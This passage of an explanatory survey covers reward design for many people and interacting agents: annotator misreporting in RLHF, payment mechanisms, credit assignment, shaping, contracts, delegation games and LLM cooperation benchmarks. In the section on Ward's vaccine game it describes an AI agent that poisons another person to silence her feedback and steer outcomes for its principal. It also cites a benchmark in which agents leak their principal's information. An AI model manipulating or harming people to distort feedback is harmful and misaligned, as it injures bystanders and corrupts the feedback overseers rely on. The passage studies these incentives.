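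They also prove that the loss is small when people's weights are close to the average. They estimated preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In these datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the maximum welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. But in the chatbot data, the random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than a random model would.

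Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF gives everyone the same welfare as a random dictatorship, and is therefore strategyproof, under certain conditions. The training questions must resemble those the model will face, and the model must give each response with the probability that the fitted reward predicts. Annotators must also have fixed shares of the labels and always choose the response they prefer. If they sometimes choose the response they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they can gain by exaggerating their preferences. An honest annotator whose scores for two responses differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. By answering as if the difference were 3, she picks it 95% of the time and has more influence. Exaggerating further is always better for her, so she has no best report short of picking the response she prefers every time.

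It seems harsh to call this lying, since she just picks the response she prefers every time. But if everyone does this, the data will no longer contain the occasional mistakes that indicate how strongly people feel, as Gölz and colleagues showed.

The connection no longer holds when the KL penalty is weak, because the model then nearly always gives the Borda winner, which is B in the loan example. The three annotators who prefer A could manipulate that result even though everyone answered consistently.

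### Paying for honest reports

If people can make payments, the designer can choose the option with the highest total reported utility and still make honesty optimal. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to other decisions. Each person pays the amount by which her participation reduces the others' total utility.

With honest reports, the scheduler selects X. Ben gets 1, but without Ana he would have had 4 from schedule Z, so Ana pays 3 and keeps 7 of her 10. Ben pays nothing, since Ana would have chosen X without him. If Ben triples his numbers, the scheduler selects Z and his utility rises from 1 to 4. But Ana's falls from 10 to 4, so he pays 6 and ends up worse off than if he had reported honestly.

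The mechanism chooses the schedule with the highest total welfare, but leaves Ana and Ben with 3 units less to spend between them. It assumes that they measure utility in money, that money is worth the same to both, and that both can pay. Ben, a professor with a grant, might easily outbid a student who needs the hours more. Fickinger and colleagues make a similar objection to voting systems in which people pay to express stronger preferences, because willingness to pay also depends on wealth.

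Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals that adapt such payments to training language models, often by extending VCG, but they consider payments impractical in many real applications. One proposal, by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), is for online advertising, which seems a better fit because advertisers already pay for influence. Hao and Duan (2024) use influence instead of payment as the incentive. They collect feedback over time, identify the most accurate annotator and adjust everyone's weights. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan assume that annotators want to influence the estimated reward rather than the final policy. Weighting by accuracy also makes more sense for questions with a right answer than for the choice between schedules X and Z.

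### Agents that influence other people's feedback

A person may answer honestly and still give misleading feedback if someone else's agent has influenced her. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a game with two people who each have an AI agent. The agents will make two types of vaccine, and the people may want different proportions. Each person is supposed to state which type she prefers, and everyone sees any statement made. But one agent can first poison the other person so that she gives no feedback. Her agent then doesn't learn what she wants, and the first agent may get a mix of vaccines closer to what its own principal prefers.

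In this game, the manipulating agent is loyal to its principal and does not tamper with its own reward. It harms the other person because her feedback controls a rival agent. Teaching it more accurately what its principal wants would not remove this incentive unless the principal also cares about that person.

Ward proposes giving each agent a "shared value prior", the assumption that all humans have similar rewards. The other person's answers are then evidence about the agent's own goal, so it has a reason to let her speak. Suppose an agent gains 10 by making the type its principal prefers, and initially considers both types equally likely to be the preferred one. It believes that the other person agrees with its principal 90% of the time. Hearing her answer raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%, which is worth 4, so it lets her speak if silencing her is worth 3.

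In a comment on Ward's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that this is a temporary solution at best. Suppose feedback from the agent's principal has since made the agent 95% sure that he prefers type 1. If the other person says type 2, the agent's confidence falls to about 68%, but it still makes type 1. Because her answer can no longer change what the agent makes, the agent gains nothing from hearing it and silences her.

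Ward had listed this problem himself, along with others. People's values may differ more than the agent assumes, influencing someone may be worth more than listening to her, and an agent that wants information may interrogate her to get it. He accepts Shah's point and says he isn't sure he endorses the assumption, though he thinks it is the right type of solution.

He also proves that if an agent can make someone behave in any way, and how it does so doesn't depend on her preferences, then her behaviour reveals nothing about what she wants. An observer who can't tell whether manipulation has taken place also loses information. A designer may therefore have to discount honest feedback because it could have been manipulated.

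### Evidence of strategic behaviour

The theory is much better developed than the evidence that real annotators and users misreport. The proofs show that misreporting can benefit a party, often one that knows how the method works and what the others will report. An annotator who earns a fixed wage and never uses the finished model may have neither this knowledge nor a reason to misreport. A company whose products a chatbot recommends has a stronger motive to submit false ratings.

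Fickinger and colleagues discuss one case with real users, the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and which learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its tweets by sending it large numbers of extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where senders face consequences for such messages.

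The Tay incident shows that some people will change what they say to a machine to change what it learns. It is weaker evidence for the models in this section, because the pranksters may have enjoyed sending the messages as much as the result, and because they were users of a public chatbot rather than hired annotators.

Researchers can't easily settle the question with existing preference data, because they infer people's true preferences from the same answers that might be false. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people gave a different answer 6.9% of the time when they saw an identical question again, so an inconsistent answer is poor evidence of a lie. Researchers could test for misreporting more directly by telling some annotators that their answers will train a model they must later use, telling others that their answers will have no effect, and comparing how the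 two groups judge the same responses.

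## Rewards for several agents that interact

Even if everyone reports honestly and every agent gets the reward its principal wants, the result can be bad when the agents interact. In the loading-bay example, each robot's reward correctly measures how its own company fares. Yet both robots push in and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by queuing. If only one pushes in, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call such a conflict between individual and collective interest a social dilemma.

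### Counting the other agent's payoff

One remedy is to make each robot care about the other. Suppose each robot's reward gives weight α to the other's payoff and 1 − α to its own. Robot A's rewards are then:

| | B queues | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **A queues** | 3 | 5α |
| **A pushes in** | 5 − 5α | 1 |

If B queues, queuing is a best response for A when 3 ≥ 5 − 5α, which means α ≥ 0.4. If B pushes in, queuing is a best response when 5α ≥ 1, which means α ≥ 0.2. Both robots therefore queue when α is above 0.4 and push in, as before, when it is below 0.2.

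When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, each robot gets a higher reward by doing the opposite of what the other does. With α = 0.3, in two equilibria one robot queues and the other pushes in, so one company gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a third equilibrium, each robot chooses at random with equal odds, and both companies average 2.25. A little altruism raises the total, but it can leave one company worse off than if both robots were selfish.

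Altruism can also be exploited. If A has α = 0.5 and B has α = 0, B pushes in whatever A does. A then queues, because its reward is 2.5 for queuing and 1 for pushing in. A's company earns 0, although a selfish robot would have earned it 1. Each company might choose between α = 0 and α = 0.5 for its own robot. Two altruistic robots then earn 3 each, two selfish ones earn 1 each, and a selfish robot that meets an altruistic one earns 5 while the other earns 0. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the companies face the same dilemma when they choose the rewards.

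### Team rewards and credit

A designer who controls all the agents can prevent this by giving each one the team's total as its reward. In the loading bay, this is the α = 0.5 reward multiplied by two, so both robots queue. However, an agent can no longer tell from its reward how much it contributed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this the credit assignment problem.

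Suppose ten robots work independently, each robot's daily result has a standard deviation of 1, and every robot's reward is the sum of all ten results. The other nine robots then add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the tenth robot's reward. If that robot tries something that improves its own daily result by 0.1, it needs about 900 days of data before the standard error from this noise falls to 0.1.

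A difference reward removes this noise by subtracting what the team would have earned without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(team) − G(team without i)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes its difference reward by as much as it changes the team's total. The designer needs a way to estimate the second term, such as a simulator or a second run with the agent removed.

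Difference rewards may not add up to the team's total. Suppose robot C delivers goods worth 12, but only if robot A or robot B opens a gate. If both A and B are at the gate, the team would still earn 12 if one of them left, so A and B each have a difference reward of 0, while C has a difference reward of 12. If B leaves, A and C each have a difference reward of 12, although the team still earns only 12.

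The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies coalitions, divides the total exactly. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)]

where v is what a group can earn by itself. A adds 12 only if it joins after C and before B, which happens in one of the six orders. C adds 12 unless it joins first.

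| Robot | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A (gate) | 0 | 2 |
| B (gate) | 0 | 2 |
| C (delivery) | 12 | 8 |

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists properties that make this division attractive. The values add up to what the whole team produces, agents with the same contributions get the same credit, and an agent that never adds anything gets none. But the calculation needs the value of every possible group, and 20 agents can form about a million groups.

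*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to train teams of language models, and claims that they prevent both inflated credit and free-riding. They do prevent inflated credit, because the shares add up to the total. The claim about free-riding is too strong if each agent's effort lowers its own utility. Suppose two robots must work together to lift a crate worth 10, and the effort lowers one robot's utility by 6 and the other's by 1. Lifting it produces a net gain of 3, but each robot's Shapley value is 5, so the first robot does better by refusing. With difference rewards of 10 each, both would lift. A designer can give rewards totalling 20 for a crate worth 10 because they are training signals, whereas a company dividing real money can't pay out more than it has earned.

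*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method for language-model agents that use tools. The method also starts from Shapley values, but the paper describes estimating them for all agents as intractable, so the method instead compares the team's reward with its reward when one agent's part is masked. This difference reward would give both gate robots nothing.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares difference rewards and Shapley values with simple averaging. It recommends difference rewards as the default for their precision and efficiency, and Shapley values when fairness matters most and the budget allows. In its tests, Shapley-style credit tended to reward agents for reviewing one another's work and building consensus, which had little influence on the decisive steps of the reasoning.

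### Several equilibria

A reward that makes good joint behaviour an equilibrium may also allow worse equilibria. Suppose two robots can each go to a heavy crate or collect small parcels. If both go to the crate, they lift it and each get a reward of 5. A robot that goes to the crate alone gets 0, and a robot that collects parcels gets 3 whatever the other does. Both going to the crate is an equilibrium, but so is both collecting parcels. If each robot thinks the other is equally likely to do either, its expected reward is 2.5 for going to the crate and 3 for collecting parcels. Going to the crate is better only if the other robot is more than 60% likely to go there too.

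Game theorists call the parcel equilibrium risk-dominant because it is the safer choice for a robot that does not know what the other will do. According to Garrido-Merchán, agents that learn independently, with some noise, tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium gives every agent a higher reward.

Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate. If two robots meet in a corridor, both keeping left works as well as both keeping right. A central planner can choose either, but a robot that has learned to keep left may meet one that has learned to keep right, and they will block each other. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating the team as a single agent preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which optimal joint action each agent will follow. The designer has to supply a convention or train robots together if they will later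 meet.

Potential-based shaping can help agents reach a good equilibrium. The designer gives each agent its own potential and adds the resulting shaping term to its reward. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Devlin and Kudenko extended the single-agent guarantee to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by the same amount under all of its policies, so its best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) also proves the converse, that any added reward not of this form could change the equilibria in some game.

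Shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it may change which one the agents reach. A higher potential near the heavy crate makes both robots visit it more often while they learn, so they are more likely to meet there. A higher potential near the parcels has the opposite effect. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the designer's hints. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) treats the choice of added reward as an optimisation problem, in which a designer looks for the modification that leads to the best equilibrium. Shaping can't solve the prisoner's dilemma at the loading bay, because pushing in remains the only equilibrium.

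The guarantee also requires the shaping term and the learning algorithm to use the same discount factor. *SAT-MARL* used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments and found little practical difference. But with those values, a robot that enters a state with a potential of 1 and leaves ten steps later keeps about 0.4 of the bonus, so a designer could accidentally reward it for repeatedly entering and leaving.

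Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) removed another restriction by allowing the potential of a state to change during learning, so the designer can revise her hints as the agents improve. In deterministic environments, *ARMS* (2026) goes beyond potentials by replacing each agent's reward with another that preserves the same ordering, and proves that this doesn't change the Nash equilibria.

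### Contracts between agents

Agents can also change the game themselves by agreeing to transfer reward to one another. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) describes contracts that set these transfers based on the state and on what each agent does. An agent can propose a contract, and any agent can veto it. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other, and if both defect, the transfers cancel.

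The loading bay needs a larger payment. With a payment of 1.5, a robot that pushes in while the other queues keeps 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get by queuing. A payment of 2.5 leaves it with only 2.5, and gives the robot that queued 2.5 instead of 0. Queuing is then each robot's best response, whatever the other does. Selfish robots would sign this contract because they expect 3 each with it and 1 without it, and neither ever has to pay. *Formal Contracts* reports that agents trained with contracts came close to the optimal result in several environments.

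Contracts between agents are incomplete in the same way as contracts between a designer and an agent. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that agents may have to specify terms for every joint action in every state. Five robots with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions per state. The paper's agreements therefore only transfer rewards and don't require any particular behaviour. For example, if two robots each sign over 40% of their payoff to the other, each ends up with 0.6 of its own payoff and 0.4 of the other's. This is the reward with α = 0.4, at which queuing becomes a best response to both choices. The agreement binds both companies, so neither can be exploited, as a company could be if it made its robot altruistic on its own.

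### Proportional fairness

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object to altruism that only adds up payoffs. By that standard, a healthy person might have to give a stranger a kidney, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They replace payoffs with their logarithms, so that each agent maximises

log(own payoff) + α × (sum of the logs of the others' payoffs)

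With α = 1, everyone maximises the sum of the logarithms, which ranks sure outcomes in the same order as Nash welfare. Telecommunications engineers call this objective proportional fairness. For the prisoner's dilemma, Xu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once α reaches

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff from cooperating with a defector. All payoffs must be positive. The loading bay has a payoff of 0, so the designer has to add a constant before taking logarithms. The next table shows how much altruism makes queuing a best response with two different constants. The first row uses the same weights without logarithms, so its thresholds differ from the earlier 0.4 and 0.2, which came from a formula that also reduced the weight on the robot's own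 payoff.

| Reward | If the other queues | If the other pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain payoffs | α ≥ 0.67 | α ≥ 0.25 |
| Logarithms, after adding 1 | α ≥ 0.29 | α ≥ 0.63 |
| Logarithms, after adding 10 | α ≥ 0.55 | α ≥ 0.31 |

With a constant of 1 and α = 0.5, a robot queues if the other queues and pushes in if the other pushes in. A selfish robot can't exploit it, so a company loses nothing by using this reward. Two such robots may still both push in, because that is also an equilibrium. With a constant of 10 and the same α, the robot gives way to one that pushes in, so a selfish robot can exploit it. The constant sets the zero point, so the designer has to justify her choice of it, as with any use of Nash welfare.

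Xu and colleagues tested their objective in CleanUp, a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents get a reward for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted. An agent can't clean the river and pick apples at the same time. Seven agents with separate neural networks trained for 300,000 steps in episodes of 100 steps. Xu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything.

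Agents trained for proportional fairness (α = 1) picked about 120 apples per episode by the end of training and shared them fairly evenly. Agents trained to maximise total reward picked about 40, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Only two of them learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak connection between an agent's actions and a reward that mostly comes from others. Their method divides each agent's gain by its expected return, so an extra apple for an agent that expects 2 counts ten times as much as one for an agent that expects 20.

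The comparison is better evidence about learning than about the two objectives. A joint policy that yields 120 apples also has higher total welfare than one that yields 40, so the agents trained to maximise total welfare failed to do so. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that newer algorithms might improve the utilitarian result, and they have not proved that their own method converges to an equilibrium. When they varied α with their main algorithm, α = 0.7 produced the most apples and full altruism did worst. With α = 0.2, the harvest fell because the agents coordinated less on cleaning the river.

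### Fair contracts for unequal agents

Agents may also differ in ability. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, study a principal who offers every agent the same share of what it produces and keeps the rest. A hidden skill level multiplies each agent's output. Each agent pays a fixed cost for working and can reject the offer. The share changes total wealth only by influencing whether the agents accept and how they work. If their actions stay the same, it just redistributes wealth between the principal and the agents.

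A principal who learns to maximise only her own profit tends to offer shares that barely cover the agents' costs, which leaves them little reason to explore and improve. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore add a fairness term, weighted by λ, to her objective. One version adds the agents' total output, and another subtracts the variance of everyone's wealth, including her own. She can't maximise equality alone, because everyone is also equal when nobody produces anything.

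Tłuczek and colleagues ran experiments in two environments with two agents each. In the Coin Game, agents collect coins that are worth 1 in their own colour and 0.2 in the other agent's colour, multiplied by the collecting agent's skill. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. The table shows averages over five training runs. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. For the two fair principals, the table uses the values of λ that the researchers chose for their main comparison.

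| Principal | Coin Game: total wealth | Equality | Poorest party | Gather-Trade-Build: total wealth | Equality | Poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises own profit | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 0.85 | 17.7 |
| Always gives agents two thirds | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 0.92 | 38.3 |
| Rewards total output | 43.0 | 0.85 | 6.9 | 189.9 | 0.86 | 31.5 |
| Penalises variance | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 0.91 | 75.5 |

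In the Coin Game, penalising variance made the poorest party richer without lowering the total. The fixed share, which would equalise wealth if the agents had the same skill, already did nearly as well. In Gather-Trade-Build, the total was 306.4 with λ at 0.1, but 152.3 and 173.7 with λ at 1 and 1.5, both below the fixed share's 180.7. The best setting also varied a lot between runs. The claim that fairness does not lower the total is therefore well supported in the Coin Game but depends on λ in Gather-Trade-Build.

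### Agents that serve different principals

Often no single designer controls all the rewards. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. A delegation game consists of two games with the same actions, one with the agents' payoffs and the other with the principals'.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the autobahn, congestion costs each of them 3, and if both choose the beachfront, it costs each of them 2. The cars' payoffs are:

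| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they took turns on the autobahn, each would average 4. The passengers may also want something else, such as a scenic drive. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, between a principal and her agent, from problems of cooperation, between agents. Either kind can come from a lack of alignment or capability.

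| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | The car prefers the autobahn, but its passenger prefers the beachfront. | The car miscalculates the best route. |
| **Cooperation** | Both cars want the autobahn to themselves. | The cars can't communicate or plan well enough to avoid congestion. |

Each of the four has a measure from 0 to 1. Individual alignment compares the preferences of agent and principal after putting their utilities on a common scale. It is 1 if their preferences are the same and 0 if they are opposite. Individual capability is the fraction of the possible improvement that an agent achieves, given what the others do. For example, if the other car takes the autobahn, a car gets 3 by taking it too and 2 otherwise, so choosing the autobahn 80% of the time gives a capability of 0.8.

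Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total. With the scaling that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, it is about 0.35 for the two cars and 0.08 for the loading bay. It would be 0 if one agent's gain were always the other's loss. Collective capability depends on how far agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best outcome. It is 0 if both cars stay on the autobahn and 1 if they take turns.

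Sourbut and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium can be almost as bad as possible even under perfect control, where every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always chooses a best response. Suppose the loading-bay payoffs were 5, 4.9, 0.1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pushing in would still be each robot's best response, so both companies would get 0.1 although they could have had 4.9. Aligning either robot more closely with its company would not help, because each already has exactly its company's preferences.

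Similar preferences may not help either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both players would receive 100 if they both named 100, but each gains by naming one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses are possible even as collective alignment approaches 1.

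Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best possible:

loss ≤ M + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

M measures how badly the agents are aligned with their own principals. The agents' average welfare is w* at best and w₀ in their worst Nash equilibrium, and mistakes by individual agents can reduce it to w_ε. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R is a remainder for cases where the conversion differs between people. If each passenger's payoffs match her car's and the cars make no mistakes, the limit is (1 − CC)(4 − 3), so the passengers lose at most 1 each on average if the cars don't cooperate, and nothing if they cooperate perfectly.

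The scales of the agents' utilities matter even when all the agents are fully aligned and capable. Such agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, so the result is Pareto efficient for the principals. But it is guaranteed to maximise the principals' total welfare only if the agents' utility scales match those of the principals.

To test these relationships, Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games for each setting, with about ten outcomes per game. They kept three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in small games. The relationships also held with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser. The simulations selected outcomes that matched a given level of capability rather than training agents, so they can't show how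 often real systems would fail to cooperate.

In practice, a principal would need to estimate the measures from behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer sees what the agents achieved but not what they could have achieved. Their method for estimating capability requires observing the agents both alone and together.

### Tests with language-model agents

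Researchers have started to test both control and cooperation in language models. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) examines an agent that takes instructions from a principal and talks separately to someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's, such as a vendor. The agent should not leak the principal's information or give in to pressure, but it should still carry out the principal's cooperative requests. The benchmark tests 13 models on 75 multi-turn tasks. A fixed prompt with seven rules in order of priority, based on more than 50 failed runs, limited Claude Sonnet's harm rate to 19.4%. Nine models stayed at or below 20% with this prompt, but 20% is still a high rate for an agent that negotiates with someone's money. The benchmark also measures only loyalty, and two perfectly loyal agents could still fail to cooperate with each other, for example by both pushing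 in at the loading bay.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test cooperation among LLM agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They consider assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each user benefits if her assistant sends many requests, but if too many do, the service slows down for everyone.

Three games of 20 rounds each represent conflicts between individual and group interests. In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. Everyone gets 2 units per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A contributor gets back 0.5 of her own unit in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute keep an extra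 1. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but if everyone harvests intensively in a single round, they destroy it permanently.

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each describe selfish and collective strategies in words and then turn their own descriptions into programs. A developer can inspect such a program before using it, and hundreds of these programs can play without further calls to the model. The full set contained 9,216 strategies.

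They then simulated 512 users who compared results in pairs and tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever had earned more. In larger groups, the population converged on mostly selfish strategies, with low welfare for everyone. Like the companies that choose a reward for their robots, each user gains by choosing a selfish assistant, even if all users would prefer a population of cooperative ones. The models' strategies also differed substantially in how much welfare they achieved when playing among themselves.

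The simulated assistants were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so they couldn't build reputations or agree on contracts. Willis and colleagues don't claim to predict how quickly any real population would reach these equilibria. They propose using such simulations before deployment to find where assistants need additional mechanisms to support cooperation.
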